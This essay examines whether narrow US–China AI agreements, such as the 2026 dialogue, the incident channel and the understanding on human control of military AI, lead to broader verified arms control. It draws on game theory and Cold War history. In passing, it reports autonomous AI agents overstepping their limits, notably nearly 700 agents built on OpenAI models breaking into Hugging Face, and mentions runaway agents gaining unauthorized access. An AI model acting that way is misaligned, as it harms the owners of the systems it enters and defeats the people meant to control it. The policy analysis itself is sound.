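# Do narrow US–China AI agreements lead to broader AI arms control?

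## What the question asks

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a line of communication for serious AI incidents. The American account, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "AI". Neither account mentions any limit on what the two countries may build, test or deploy.

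The agreement revived an old argument about arms control. According to the building-block theory, small agreements make larger ones more likely because they create trust, communication channels, institutions and habits that later negotiators can use. Some critics reply that small agreements produce false assurance, a belief that a danger has shrunk more than it has. Others think that such agreements only reflect the state of relations when leaders sign them. Judging between these views requires defining what counts as a small agreement, what counts as a large one, and what it means for one to lead to the other.

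### The basic terms

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the possession, development, testing or use of weapons, or of technology with military value. The usual example is SALT, the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which in 1972 produced the first limits on the two sides' strategic nuclear forces. US restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips may well constrain Chinese military AI, but they are not arms control because the United States imposed them alone. The US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict that access on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

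AI falls under the definition because it has military value, even though most of its users are civilians. According to a May analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), commercial models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Attackers can use this ability as readily as defenders can.

A confidence-building measure is an agreement to communicate, notify or follow rules of conduct that lowers the risk of accident or misreading without limiting forces. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, but neither gave up any ships. Another kind of confidence-building measure is a hotline, a direct line between two governments for use in a crisis. The best-known is the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The AI incident channel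 is a similar measure. Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared it to a Cold War "red telephone", which is a fair comparison as long as it isn't taken to mean that the channel limits weapons.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the 1972 nuclear limits, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos.

### The range of possible AI agreements

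AI agreements differ in how much freedom of action a government gives up and how much it must reveal to its rival. Talks require the least of both. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two governments have held a first session of their dialogue and placed it under the trade consultations led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some supporters want the dialogue to go no further than talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiations, and wanted to exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models.

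An incident channel demands slightly more, since someone has to staff it and know when to use it. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. After an accident the caller explains a mistake, but a side that launched an attack has every reason to claim that it was an accident, and the listener has to decide whether to believe that.

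In a declaration on use, a government states that it will not employ AI in certain ways. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appeared in no written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asked whether a commander could simply approve the operation as a whole or a person would have to confirm each strike. Such ambiguity makes declarations hard to rank. A promise about how armies will fight is, on paper, a larger concession than a telephone line, but it may barely constrain a government if its terms are undefined and compliance can't be checked.

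Shared testing practice means each side tells the other how it examines advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said he expected such an exchange. Sharing a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon also reveals some of what the testers know and worry about.

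Notification duties go beyond an incident channel because they require the governments to call each other about incidents, rather than just allowing them to. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold above which one must tell the other, he said, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system.

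How useful such a duty is would depend on the threshold chosen. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In the same VOA report, Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Triolo's trigger would seem to cover that incident, but Chan's might not.

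Verified limits on development or deployment are the most demanding kind of agreement, because each side must accept a cap or a ban and let the other check its compliance. The two countries could, for example, cap the computing power used to train a single model and allow inspections of large data centres, or ban a class of autonomous weapon and agree on how to detect violations. The United States and China have made no agreement of this kind. The step from notification duties to verified limits is much larger than any other in the range, because a government that only has to notify can still build whatever it likes.

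States don't have to adopt these forms of agreement in order. Two governments could sign a verified limit without ever having shared a testing method, or exchange test results for decades without ever discussing a limit. According to the building-block theory, narrow agreements tend to lead to broader ones, but the fact that agreements range from narrow to broad is not by itself evidence for this.

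### Sequence, cause and value

People who say that small agreements "lead to" large ones may mean that the small ones came first, that they made the large ones more likely, or that they are worth having whether or not large ones follow. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

The claim that narrow agreements come before broader ones can be checked with dates alone. The 1963 hotline, for example, came before the 1972 nuclear limits. But this order is almost guaranteed. Governments must talk before they can negotiate a treaty, so talks precede every negotiated limit, including limits the talks did nothing to bring about. Small agreements are also easier to reach than large ones and therefore more common, so the decade before a major treaty will usually include a few.

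The claim about cause is the building-block theory itself, and it comes up often in diplomatic reasoning. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, suggested that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, since "that can also build more mutual trust". He was speaking of farm trade, which he contrasted with harder subjects such as AI and chip controls. For the theory to hold, trust built through agreements on soybeans or a telephone line must carry over to limits on a technology that both sides regard as decisive.

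The claim that narrow agreements are valuable in themselves does not depend on broader ones following. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If the AI incident channel prevents one such misreading, it will have been worthwhile even without a later arms control treaty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, takes roughly this position. According to VOA, he told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still thought dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

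Defenders of the channel therefore change the subject when they answer doubts about its consequences by praising its usefulness in a crisis. Critics do the same when they conclude that an earlier hotline was useless because nothing followed from it. The channel's value in itself can also be negative. If officials trust a channel that nobody answers and neglect other precautions, they may be worse off than with no channel.

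### Why the causal claim needs a counterfactual

To say that a small agreement made a large one more likely is to compare what happened with a counterfactual, that is, with what would have happened had the governments not made the small agreement and had everything else stayed the same. If *S* stands for the small agreement, *L* for the large one and *C* for the political conditions of the time, the building-block theory holds that

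P(*L* | *S*, *C*) > P(*L* | no *S*, *C*).

The claim is that a broad agreement is more likely with a narrow one than without it, under the same political conditions *C*. Holding *C* fixed matters because leaders who want better relations tend to sign both kinds of agreement, so a simple count would find the two together even if neither affects the other.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that various rivalries include 100 periods, 40 of them thaws and 60 of them times of tension. Suppose also that the chance of a large agreement is 50 percent in a thaw and 10 percent in a time of tension, and that a small agreement doesn't change either chance.

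| Political conditions | Small agreement | Periods | Large agreement followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaw | Yes | 30 | 15 |
| Thaw | No | 10 | 5 |
| Tension | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Tension | No | 50 | 5 |

In this example, small agreements have no effect on large ones, by construction. Yet a large agreement followed in 16 of the 40 periods with a small one (40 percent) and in 10 of the 60 without (about 17 percent). Someone who knew only those totals would wrongly conclude that small agreements more than double the chance of large ones. Comparing periods with and without a small agreement separately for thaws and for times of tension removes the error.

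There have been only two rivalries between nuclear-armed great powers, the US–Soviet one and the present US–China one, and the cases within each are not independent of one another. The same governments, and often the same individuals, negotiated the Cold War agreements, so a single change in the political climate could account for several of them at once. There are also more possible explanations than cases to test them on.

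The small agreements that people remember and textbooks cover also tend to be those that were followed by famous larger ones, but a fair count has to include those that were not. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has given the American and Chinese militaries a forum for discussing safety at sea and in the air since 1998, but it has not produced a limit on either side's forces. That does not refute the theory either, since narrow agreements could make broader ones more likely without leading to them in every case.

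A few well-documented cases can show more than a tally of them would. Historians can check whether later negotiators used the earlier channel, whether the same officials carried their methods from one set of talks to the next, and whether a leader cited the rival's good conduct under the small agreement as a reason to risk a larger one. For AI, if the technical staff who ran the incident channel went on to draft the definitions in a treaty on limits, that would be evidence of a link. The channel would deserve little credit if the treaty came from new leaders who wanted one anyway and started from scratch. A single case can also disprove an extreme version of the theory, such as the claim that large agreements never come without small ones before them. But a few cases cannot support a confident estimate of how much a small agreement changes the odds of a larger one.

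### What would count as broader AI arms control

Broader AI arms control means binding limits on the development, testing, possession or use of AI by both the United States and China. Each side must be able to check that the other is complying. A limit is binding if both governments accept it as an obligation in a treaty or other formal text, rather than only stating an intention.

This is stricter than the general definition of arms control, which also includes promises that nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why the stricter standard is useful. The treaty bound its members to give up germ weapons but set up no inspection system, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it.

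The November understanding on human control of military AI does not meet this standard. It would limit use if both sides kept it, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Binding notification duties, however thorough, would not meet it either, because they require governments to share information without limiting what they do with AI. Even a quite narrow AI treaty could count, since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was arms control even though it left the nuclear powers free to test underground.

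In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Trump's declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which VOA reported after the Shenzhen meeting, also suggests that a treaty is unlikely. The building-block theory could still be right, because it claims only that small agreements make such limits more likely than they would otherwise be. If the AI incident channel raised the chance of verified limits within ten years from 2 percent to 6 percent, the theory would be right about the channel, and Chan would very probably still be right about the treaty.

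## The case that small agreements lead to larger ones

The building-block theory has several versions. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each proposed ways a small agreement could make a larger one more likely. Some of these require the rivals to come to trust each other, but others would work even if they never did.

### Reciprocated concessions

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out the best-known version in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side answered threats with equal threats and waited for the other to concede first. He wanted one side to break the deadlock by making a small concession on its own, inviting the other to respond, and going further if it did. He named the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted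 his six rules for the side that goes first:

- It takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
- It varies its steps by place and by field, using science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons.
- It keeps the opponent from predicting the field, place or time of a step before the announcement.
- It sincerely means to reduce tension, since allies and enemies would soon notice a pretence.
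- It announces each step publicly in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy and invites some response in kind.
- It carries on for a considerable time, even if the opponent doesn't respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

The first and last rules are compatible if the side that goes first keeps making concessions but doesn't make them riskier until the other side responds. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to keep America secure, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. The usual example is President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union matched.

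GRIT starts without any agreement, although Osgood thought it might give negotiations the momentum they lacked. The AI incident channel is not a GRIT step, because the two governments agreed to it and neither gave anything up first. In a GRIT step on AI, one government might open a model-testing centre to the other's scientists for a year and invite the other to do the same.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT in the laboratory with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Each does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against a programmed strategy that appeared to be another person. In the GRIT version, the opponent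 declared a general intention to cooperate, announced its moves and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Other versions included deceitful announcements and tit-for-tat, in which the opponent copies the player's last move. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat. In a review published the same year, Lindskold concluded that such experiments strongly supported Osgood's proposals.

Later experiments tested parts of the method. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) varied whether the 96 participants moved before, after or at the same time as their simulated opponent. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) compared a note that made cooperation conditional ("If you cooperate, I will") with one that promised it outright. In another experiment, players cooperated more with an opponent that turned conciliatory if it had earlier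 answered penalties with equal penalties. The effect soon faded, probably because the opponent had stopped punishing players who exploited its conciliation.

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed work of this kind alongside studies of real disputes between nations. He concluded that both showed that general reciprocity, combined with unilateral gestures to break out of mutual competition, usually wins an adversary's cooperation. This is good evidence that rivals can escape a deadlock, but weaker evidence that small steps lead to large ones. The standard game offers the same payoffs in every round, so a player who cooperates in round 30 risks no more than in round 1.

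Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear policy specialist who thinks GRIT could help Washington and Moscow resume arms control, acknowledges a similar gap. She cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who pointed out that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival who behaves well on minor issues will also do so when more is at stake and cheating is more tempting. In 1980, Osgood drew up a longer list of criteria that put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

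### Starting small

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, the economist Joel Watson (1999) modeled two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They decide together how much to put at stake over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. If the stakes start small and grow, an honest partner can't lose much at first, and a dishonest one may reveal itself before the stakes are high. Honest partners can therefore begin cooperating even if each thinks the other is probably dishonest.

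How quickly dishonest partners reveal themselves depends on whether both sides can commit to a schedule. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson found that they may do so quickly if the partners can commit in advance. The 1999 model allows renegotiation. Partners who agreed to go slowly may later both prefer to speed up, so a plan is credible only if they would not want to abandon it partway. Watson found that a strict version of this condition leaves a single outcome, in which the partners still start small but take longer to tell the honest from the dishonest. Governments are closer to this second case, because a president cannot bind a successor to a timetable for larger agreements.

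A small first agreement is like a buyer's trial order with a new supplier. The buyer can go elsewhere if the goods are bad, but the United States and China can't replace each other as rivals, so neither can walk away after a disappointing trial. Starting small also works as a test only if cheating at low stakes is both tempting and visible. A dishonest government would gain very little by cheating on an agreement on a telephone line for AI incidents.

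### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd modelled how rivals might use such signals, and he developed the argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers keeping a bargain to exploiting a partner who keeps it, while an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. Each state knows which kind it is but has to guess about its rival.

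Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. A reassuring gesture must be risky enough that an untrustworthy state wouldn't copy it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state would be left defenceless if its rival cheated. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's large concessions at the end of the Cold War. In *Signaling under the security dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on laboratory subjects and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

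Costly signalling is therefore an awkward argument for the building-block theory. If trust comes from acts that a cheater would not copy, a first agreement has to be demanding, but small agreements are attractive because they require little. An example with invented numbers shows how demanding a first agreement might have to be.

Suppose two successive agreements cover a total stake of 1. The first covers a share *s*, and the second covers the rest, 1 − *s*. For each unit at stake, each side gains 1 if both show restraint, a side that cheats a restrained partner gains 1.5, and both get 0 if neither shows restraint. Cheating on the first agreement ends cooperation. If the rival keeps the first agreement, its partner takes that as a sign of good faith and enters the second.

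A cheater who breaks the first agreement gets 1.5*s* and nothing more. One who keeps the first and breaks the second gets *s* + 1.5(1 − *s*). Waiting pays better whenever

*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*) > 1.5*s*,

which simplifies to *s* < 0.75.

| Share of the stake in the first agreement | Cheater breaks the first agreement | Cheater keeps the first and breaks the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
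| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.05 |

A cheater therefore keeps the first agreement unless it carries at least three quarters of everything at stake. Honest states keep it as well, so the partner learns nothing from good conduct. If *p* is the partner's initial estimate of the chance that its rival is honest, and *q* is the chance that a cheater would keep the first agreement, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after the rival has kept it:

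*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If every cheater keeps the first agreement, *q* is 1 and the estimate stays at *p*. If only half keep it, an initial estimate of 40 percent rises to about 57 percent.

The threshold of 0.75 depends on the payoff chosen for cheating. If cheating yields *T* per unit, with *T* greater than 1, a cheater waits whenever *s* is below *T*/(2*T* − 1). The threshold is 0.6 at a payoff of 3, and it stays above one half however large the payoff grows. In this set-up, a first agreement carrying less than half of the total stake therefore can't expose a patient cheater, whatever the payoff for cheating.

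Real governments are less calculating than this. Some might cheat early for a small gain because they are impatient, or because they expect to lose power before the larger agreement comes. If a government were caught cheating on a small agreement, its rival would have good reason to refuse a large one. Small agreements can therefore provide useful warnings, but a clean record under one is poor evidence that a rival would keep a large one. If small agreements do lead to larger ones, it is probably mostly for reasons other than that they reveal good intentions.

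### Institutions and repeated play

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if each expects to go on dealing with the other, because a state that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. They called this prospect the shadow of the future. They thought it restrains states best when governments take a long view, the stakes are regular, and each side gets quick, reliable information about what the other is doing. International institutions can help by setting rules, collecting information and giving the parties regular occasions to meet.

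Suppose the illustration had a long series of agreements instead of two, each *g* times as large as the one before, and the cheater valued a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. For each unit currently at stake, cheating in this round is worth 1.5, while waiting and cheating in the next round is worth 1 + 1.5*dg*. Waiting is better whenever *dg* is greater than one third. If the stakes double each time and *d* is 0.9, then *dg* is 1.8, and the cheater waits. In the next round it faces the same choice and waits again.

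An untrustworthy state may therefore keep a series of agreements without becoming any more trustworthy. This is the strongest reply to the two-agreement example, because it gives small agreements a use even when they provide no evidence about intentions. But it works only while there is another agreement worth waiting for. Rising stakes give a cheater more reason to wait, but they also make the last agreement the largest, and by then the cheater has nothing left to wait for. Axelrod and Keohane prefer regular stakes because of a related worry, that a state may cheat when one round matters far more than the rest.

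Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that many American policymakers saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race". If officials believe that the winner will never again need the loser's cooperation, the prospect of future agreements won't restrain them much.

Expecting a deal to last can also delay agreement, because it gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms. A modest arrangement that either side can easily change avoids some of this bargaining. But if the parties come to see it as the foundation of a permanent regime, they may fight over its details as hard as they would over a treaty.

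Communication channels can help prevent retaliation for accidents. In a repeated game where players' moves sometimes go wrong, an innocent error looks like cheating and can set off retaliation. When experimenters let participants in such a game announce their intended moves, most did so honestly. The announcements increased cooperation when the rewards for cooperating were high, but reduced it when they were low. An AI incident channel could likewise stop one accident from ruining a wider relationship, but only if the two governments already had some interest in maintaining it.

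### Shared expertise and learning

Small agreements may also change what governments know, or even what they want. The political scientist Emanuel Adler made a case of this kind in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He studied an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what governments should do about it. By his account, American scientists and strategists of the late 1950s and early 1960s developed the idea that nuclear rivals could make themselves safer by limiting certain weapons together. They took this idea into the US government and, through meetings with Soviet scientists, to Moscow. Adler credited it with helping to produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

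In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.–Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished two ways governments learn. In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same ends, such as moving its missiles into hardened silos so that they can survive an attack. In complex learning, it also rethinks the ends. It might realize, for example, that it is safer when its rival's missiles can survive too, because the rival then has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Nye described US–Soviet security relations as a patchwork of partial regimes, or sets of rules and expectations, so the two governments could learn to cooperate on one danger while remaining opponents on another.

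The arithmetic in the two-agreement example doesn't refute this account, because the first agreement can help without revealing a rival's intentions. On this account, it helps by bringing experts and officials together often enough for them to settle on definitions, find shared dangers and get to know the people they would need for harder negotiations. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control over an AI agent, for example, negotiators could later use that definition in a limit on such agents.

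But Adler's history is better evidence for talks than for small agreements. American experts developed the crucial ideas before there was a treaty to administer, and unofficial meetings helped spread them. Governments also learn from events. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials at AI talks in Geneva in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Two years later, shared alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore an emergency channel. The model seems to have done more than the Geneva talks to make officials take AI risks seriously.

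Defenders of this mechanism could reply that the Geneva talks were too brief and too political for either side to learn much. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of how those talks stalled. Including experts would at least give an epistemic community a chance to form.

### Present advocates of step-by-step AI agreements

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, is probably the most prominent American to argue this way about AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that the 2024 Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons was "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could do something about AI together. He also urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. The statement could show that agreement was possible without making a broader agreement more likely.

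Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the statement took more than a year to negotiate and was harder for Beijing than it looked, because Russia had opposed similar language and talks with Washington risked exposing a difference between Russia and China. This is close to a costly-signal argument. But the difficulty he describes was diplomatic, and a Chinese government that meant to cheat on later AI limits might have been just as willing to annoy Moscow. The statement is therefore better evidence that Beijing was prepared to deal with Washington than that it would keep a more demanding agreement.

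His case for what should come next relies more on institutions and learning. He wants sustained talks between senior officials, even if modest at first, and notes that Cold War governments took years to develop testing methods, verification rules and export controls. He calls the present the opening stage of something similarly ambitious, but does not claim the nuclear model will carry over unchanged.

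Several Chinese scholars made related proposals around the time of Trump's May visit, and the newsletter aisafetychina collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University comes closest to the building-block theory. He wants to build on the nuclear consensus by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants China and the United States to agree on red lines that both can accept.

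Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends cooperating in narrow areas where interests overlap. Her list includes exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. An epistemic community could form through such contact. But she bases her argument on dangers that both countries already face, such as one side mistaking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and it would hold even if no larger agreement followed.

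Some writers support small agreements on condition that they don't grow into certain larger ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, but she wants cooperation to be limited in scope. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, and says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the talks to stay modest.

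This creates a problem for people who want small agreements to grow. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Small steps may avoid that suspicion because they require so little. But if Washington presents an incident channel as the first stage of a plan to limit Chinese AI, officials in Beijing may become suspicious of the channel too.

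## The case that symbolic agreements create false assurance

Some critics think that a small agreement can leave a country less safe than no agreement at all if leaders present it as progress against a danger that it does little to reduce. Many such agreements are shallow, meaning that they require little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. The critics make several independent objections.

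### Relaxed vigilance and spent political will

False assurance does harm by making people relax their guard. Suppose a senator believes the AI incident channel protects against runaway AI agents, and so votes against funding to protect hospital computers. The channel would then have done harm even if both governments answered every call.

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, puts much of the blame on politicians. In his foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study from the think tank National Institute for Public Policy, he writes that every American administration wants to bring home "a shiny arms control trophy". He says officials oversell the agreements they sign, then resist admitting that those agreements have failed because they have publicized them so heavily.

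The September agreement on AI would suit a leader who wanted a symbolic win. Each leader could tell his own public that he had acted, even though neither had accepted any limit. Trump had a new dialogue to announce, and the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the meeting left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved.

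An easy agreement may also weaken the political will for a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified limit on AI would gain a president 10 points of public credit and lose him 7 in fights with industry and Congress, so he has reason to pursue it. But suppose he can first sign a symbolic agreement that loses him nothing and gains him 5 points because the public then thinks the problem is half solved. The verified limit would now gain him only 5 more points and still lose him 7, so he drops it.

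Under the building-block theory, though, the first agreement also makes the second easier to reach, because officials already have the contacts and definitions they need. If the effort required falls from 7 to 4, the limit is worth pursuing again. If both effects are real, the dispute is about which is larger.

### Violations without consequences

Around 1960, much of the American debate about a nuclear test ban concerned how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, asked what would happen after a government detected one. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the consequences. Iklé developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarized in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After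 Detection—What?"*.

Iklé doubted that the injured government would do much, because it might have "long-term policies which seem more promising and important" than punishing a violation that had already happened. He also expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. An agreement can protect the state that breaks it, because a government that values the agreement has a reason to play down evidence of cheating.

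Iklé also distinguished restorative measures from punitive ones. Restorative measures put the injured country in the position it would have been in without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests. They are a weak deterrent because a country that stands to gain from undetected cheating loses nothing if it is caught. Punitive measures, such as a military build-up, leave the cheater worse off than before. But they require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms competition.

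A short calculation shows why the response matters so much. Let *G* be the gain from a violation that goes unanswered, *P* the loss to the violator if the victim punishes it, *d* the chance of detection, and *r* the chance that the victim responds once it knows. Cheating pays whenever

(1 − *dr*)*G* > *drP*.

With restorative measures alone, *P* is zero, and cheating is advantageous unless detection and response are both certain. For other cases, the table gives the penalty above which cheating is no longer advantageous.

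| Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 |

If the victim responds only 30 percent of the time, perfect detection makes little difference, but doubling the chance of a response makes a large difference.

A government could be strongly tempted to overlook a violation of an AI agreement. Suppose American investigators traced a serious cyberattack to Chinese AI agents a week before a summit. An administration that wanted to keep the dialogue going might accept the explanation that it was an accident. If it did accuse China, it might struggle to persuade others. Iklé thought the public had to see the evidence as impartial, and Roberts says that many US allies lost faith in American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that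 the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons.

Public quarrels over violations can also be a distraction. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, complained in the 1980s that technical and legal arguments about Soviet cheating drew attention away from the state of America's own forces.

Roberts points out that Iklé meant his question seriously, although opponents of arms control sometimes quote it as if it had no answer. Roberts adds that Iklé proposed a programme for deterring violations and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Later treaties also set up bodies to handle complaints, such as the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, created under the 1972 agreements. According to War on the Rocks, the September agreement on AI has no enforcement mechanism.

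### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (Gray, 1992), the British-born strategist Colin Gray argued more broadly that the hostility that makes arms control desirable also makes it fail. He reasoned that states arm because their political aims conflict. While the conflict lasts, neither side will give up weapons it thinks it needs, and once it ends, limits hardly matter because neither side fears the other. Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", borrowing the phrase from the American columnist George Will. Gray called this the arms control paradox, as Payne (2020) recounts in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*.

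The paradox suggests that hostile governments will sign only agreements that don't limit their important weapons. This does not by itself show that agreements create false assurance, but leaders may falsely reassure the public if they announce such agreements as breakthroughs. The September agreement fits Gray's argument so far because it limits nothing.

The weakest part of Gray's argument is its assumption that agreements are either impossible or unimportant. Rivals can want to avoid the same danger while disagreeing about almost everything else. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith but still accepts that neither government wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with AI. An agreement that made this less likely would matter even if the rivalry continued.

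### Pledges that bind only one side

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on any AI treaty. They argue that American law would force American companies to obey the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. They add that the honest side loses knowledge, because it stops working on the banned technology while the cheater continues. For example, under a ban on models designed for cyberattacks, American companies might become worse at recognizing such models in Chinese hands.

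Dodge believes that the United States binds itself even where the law doesn't require it. Her example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, whose terms the United States has kept even though the Senate rejected it. This may show less than she thinks, because the United States had already carried out more nuclear tests than any other country and so had less to lose by stopping.

Inspections could reduce the inequality, but Dodge and Hochberg consider them useless for AI. They note that the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change an inspector could see. (According to a closing note, Claude, an American AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. But she concludes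 that the two countries should agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

The objection about unequal burdens applies more to a treaty that limits AI than to anything the two countries have agreed so far. The incident channel restricts no technology, so China would gain little by ignoring it. The objection applies better to the November understanding on human involvement in major military operations than to the channel. If the Pentagon wrote that understanding into its orders, Congress and reporters might discover whether commanders obeyed, while outsiders would know much less about the Chinese military. But the understanding is unwritten, so it gives the Pentagon no legal duty to issue such orders.

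### Time, information and export controls

American critics disagree about whether China would welcome limits on AI. Dodge and Hochberg say it would, because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any limit that stops it catching up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that China won't accept a deal that slows AI development and leaves it permanently in second place.

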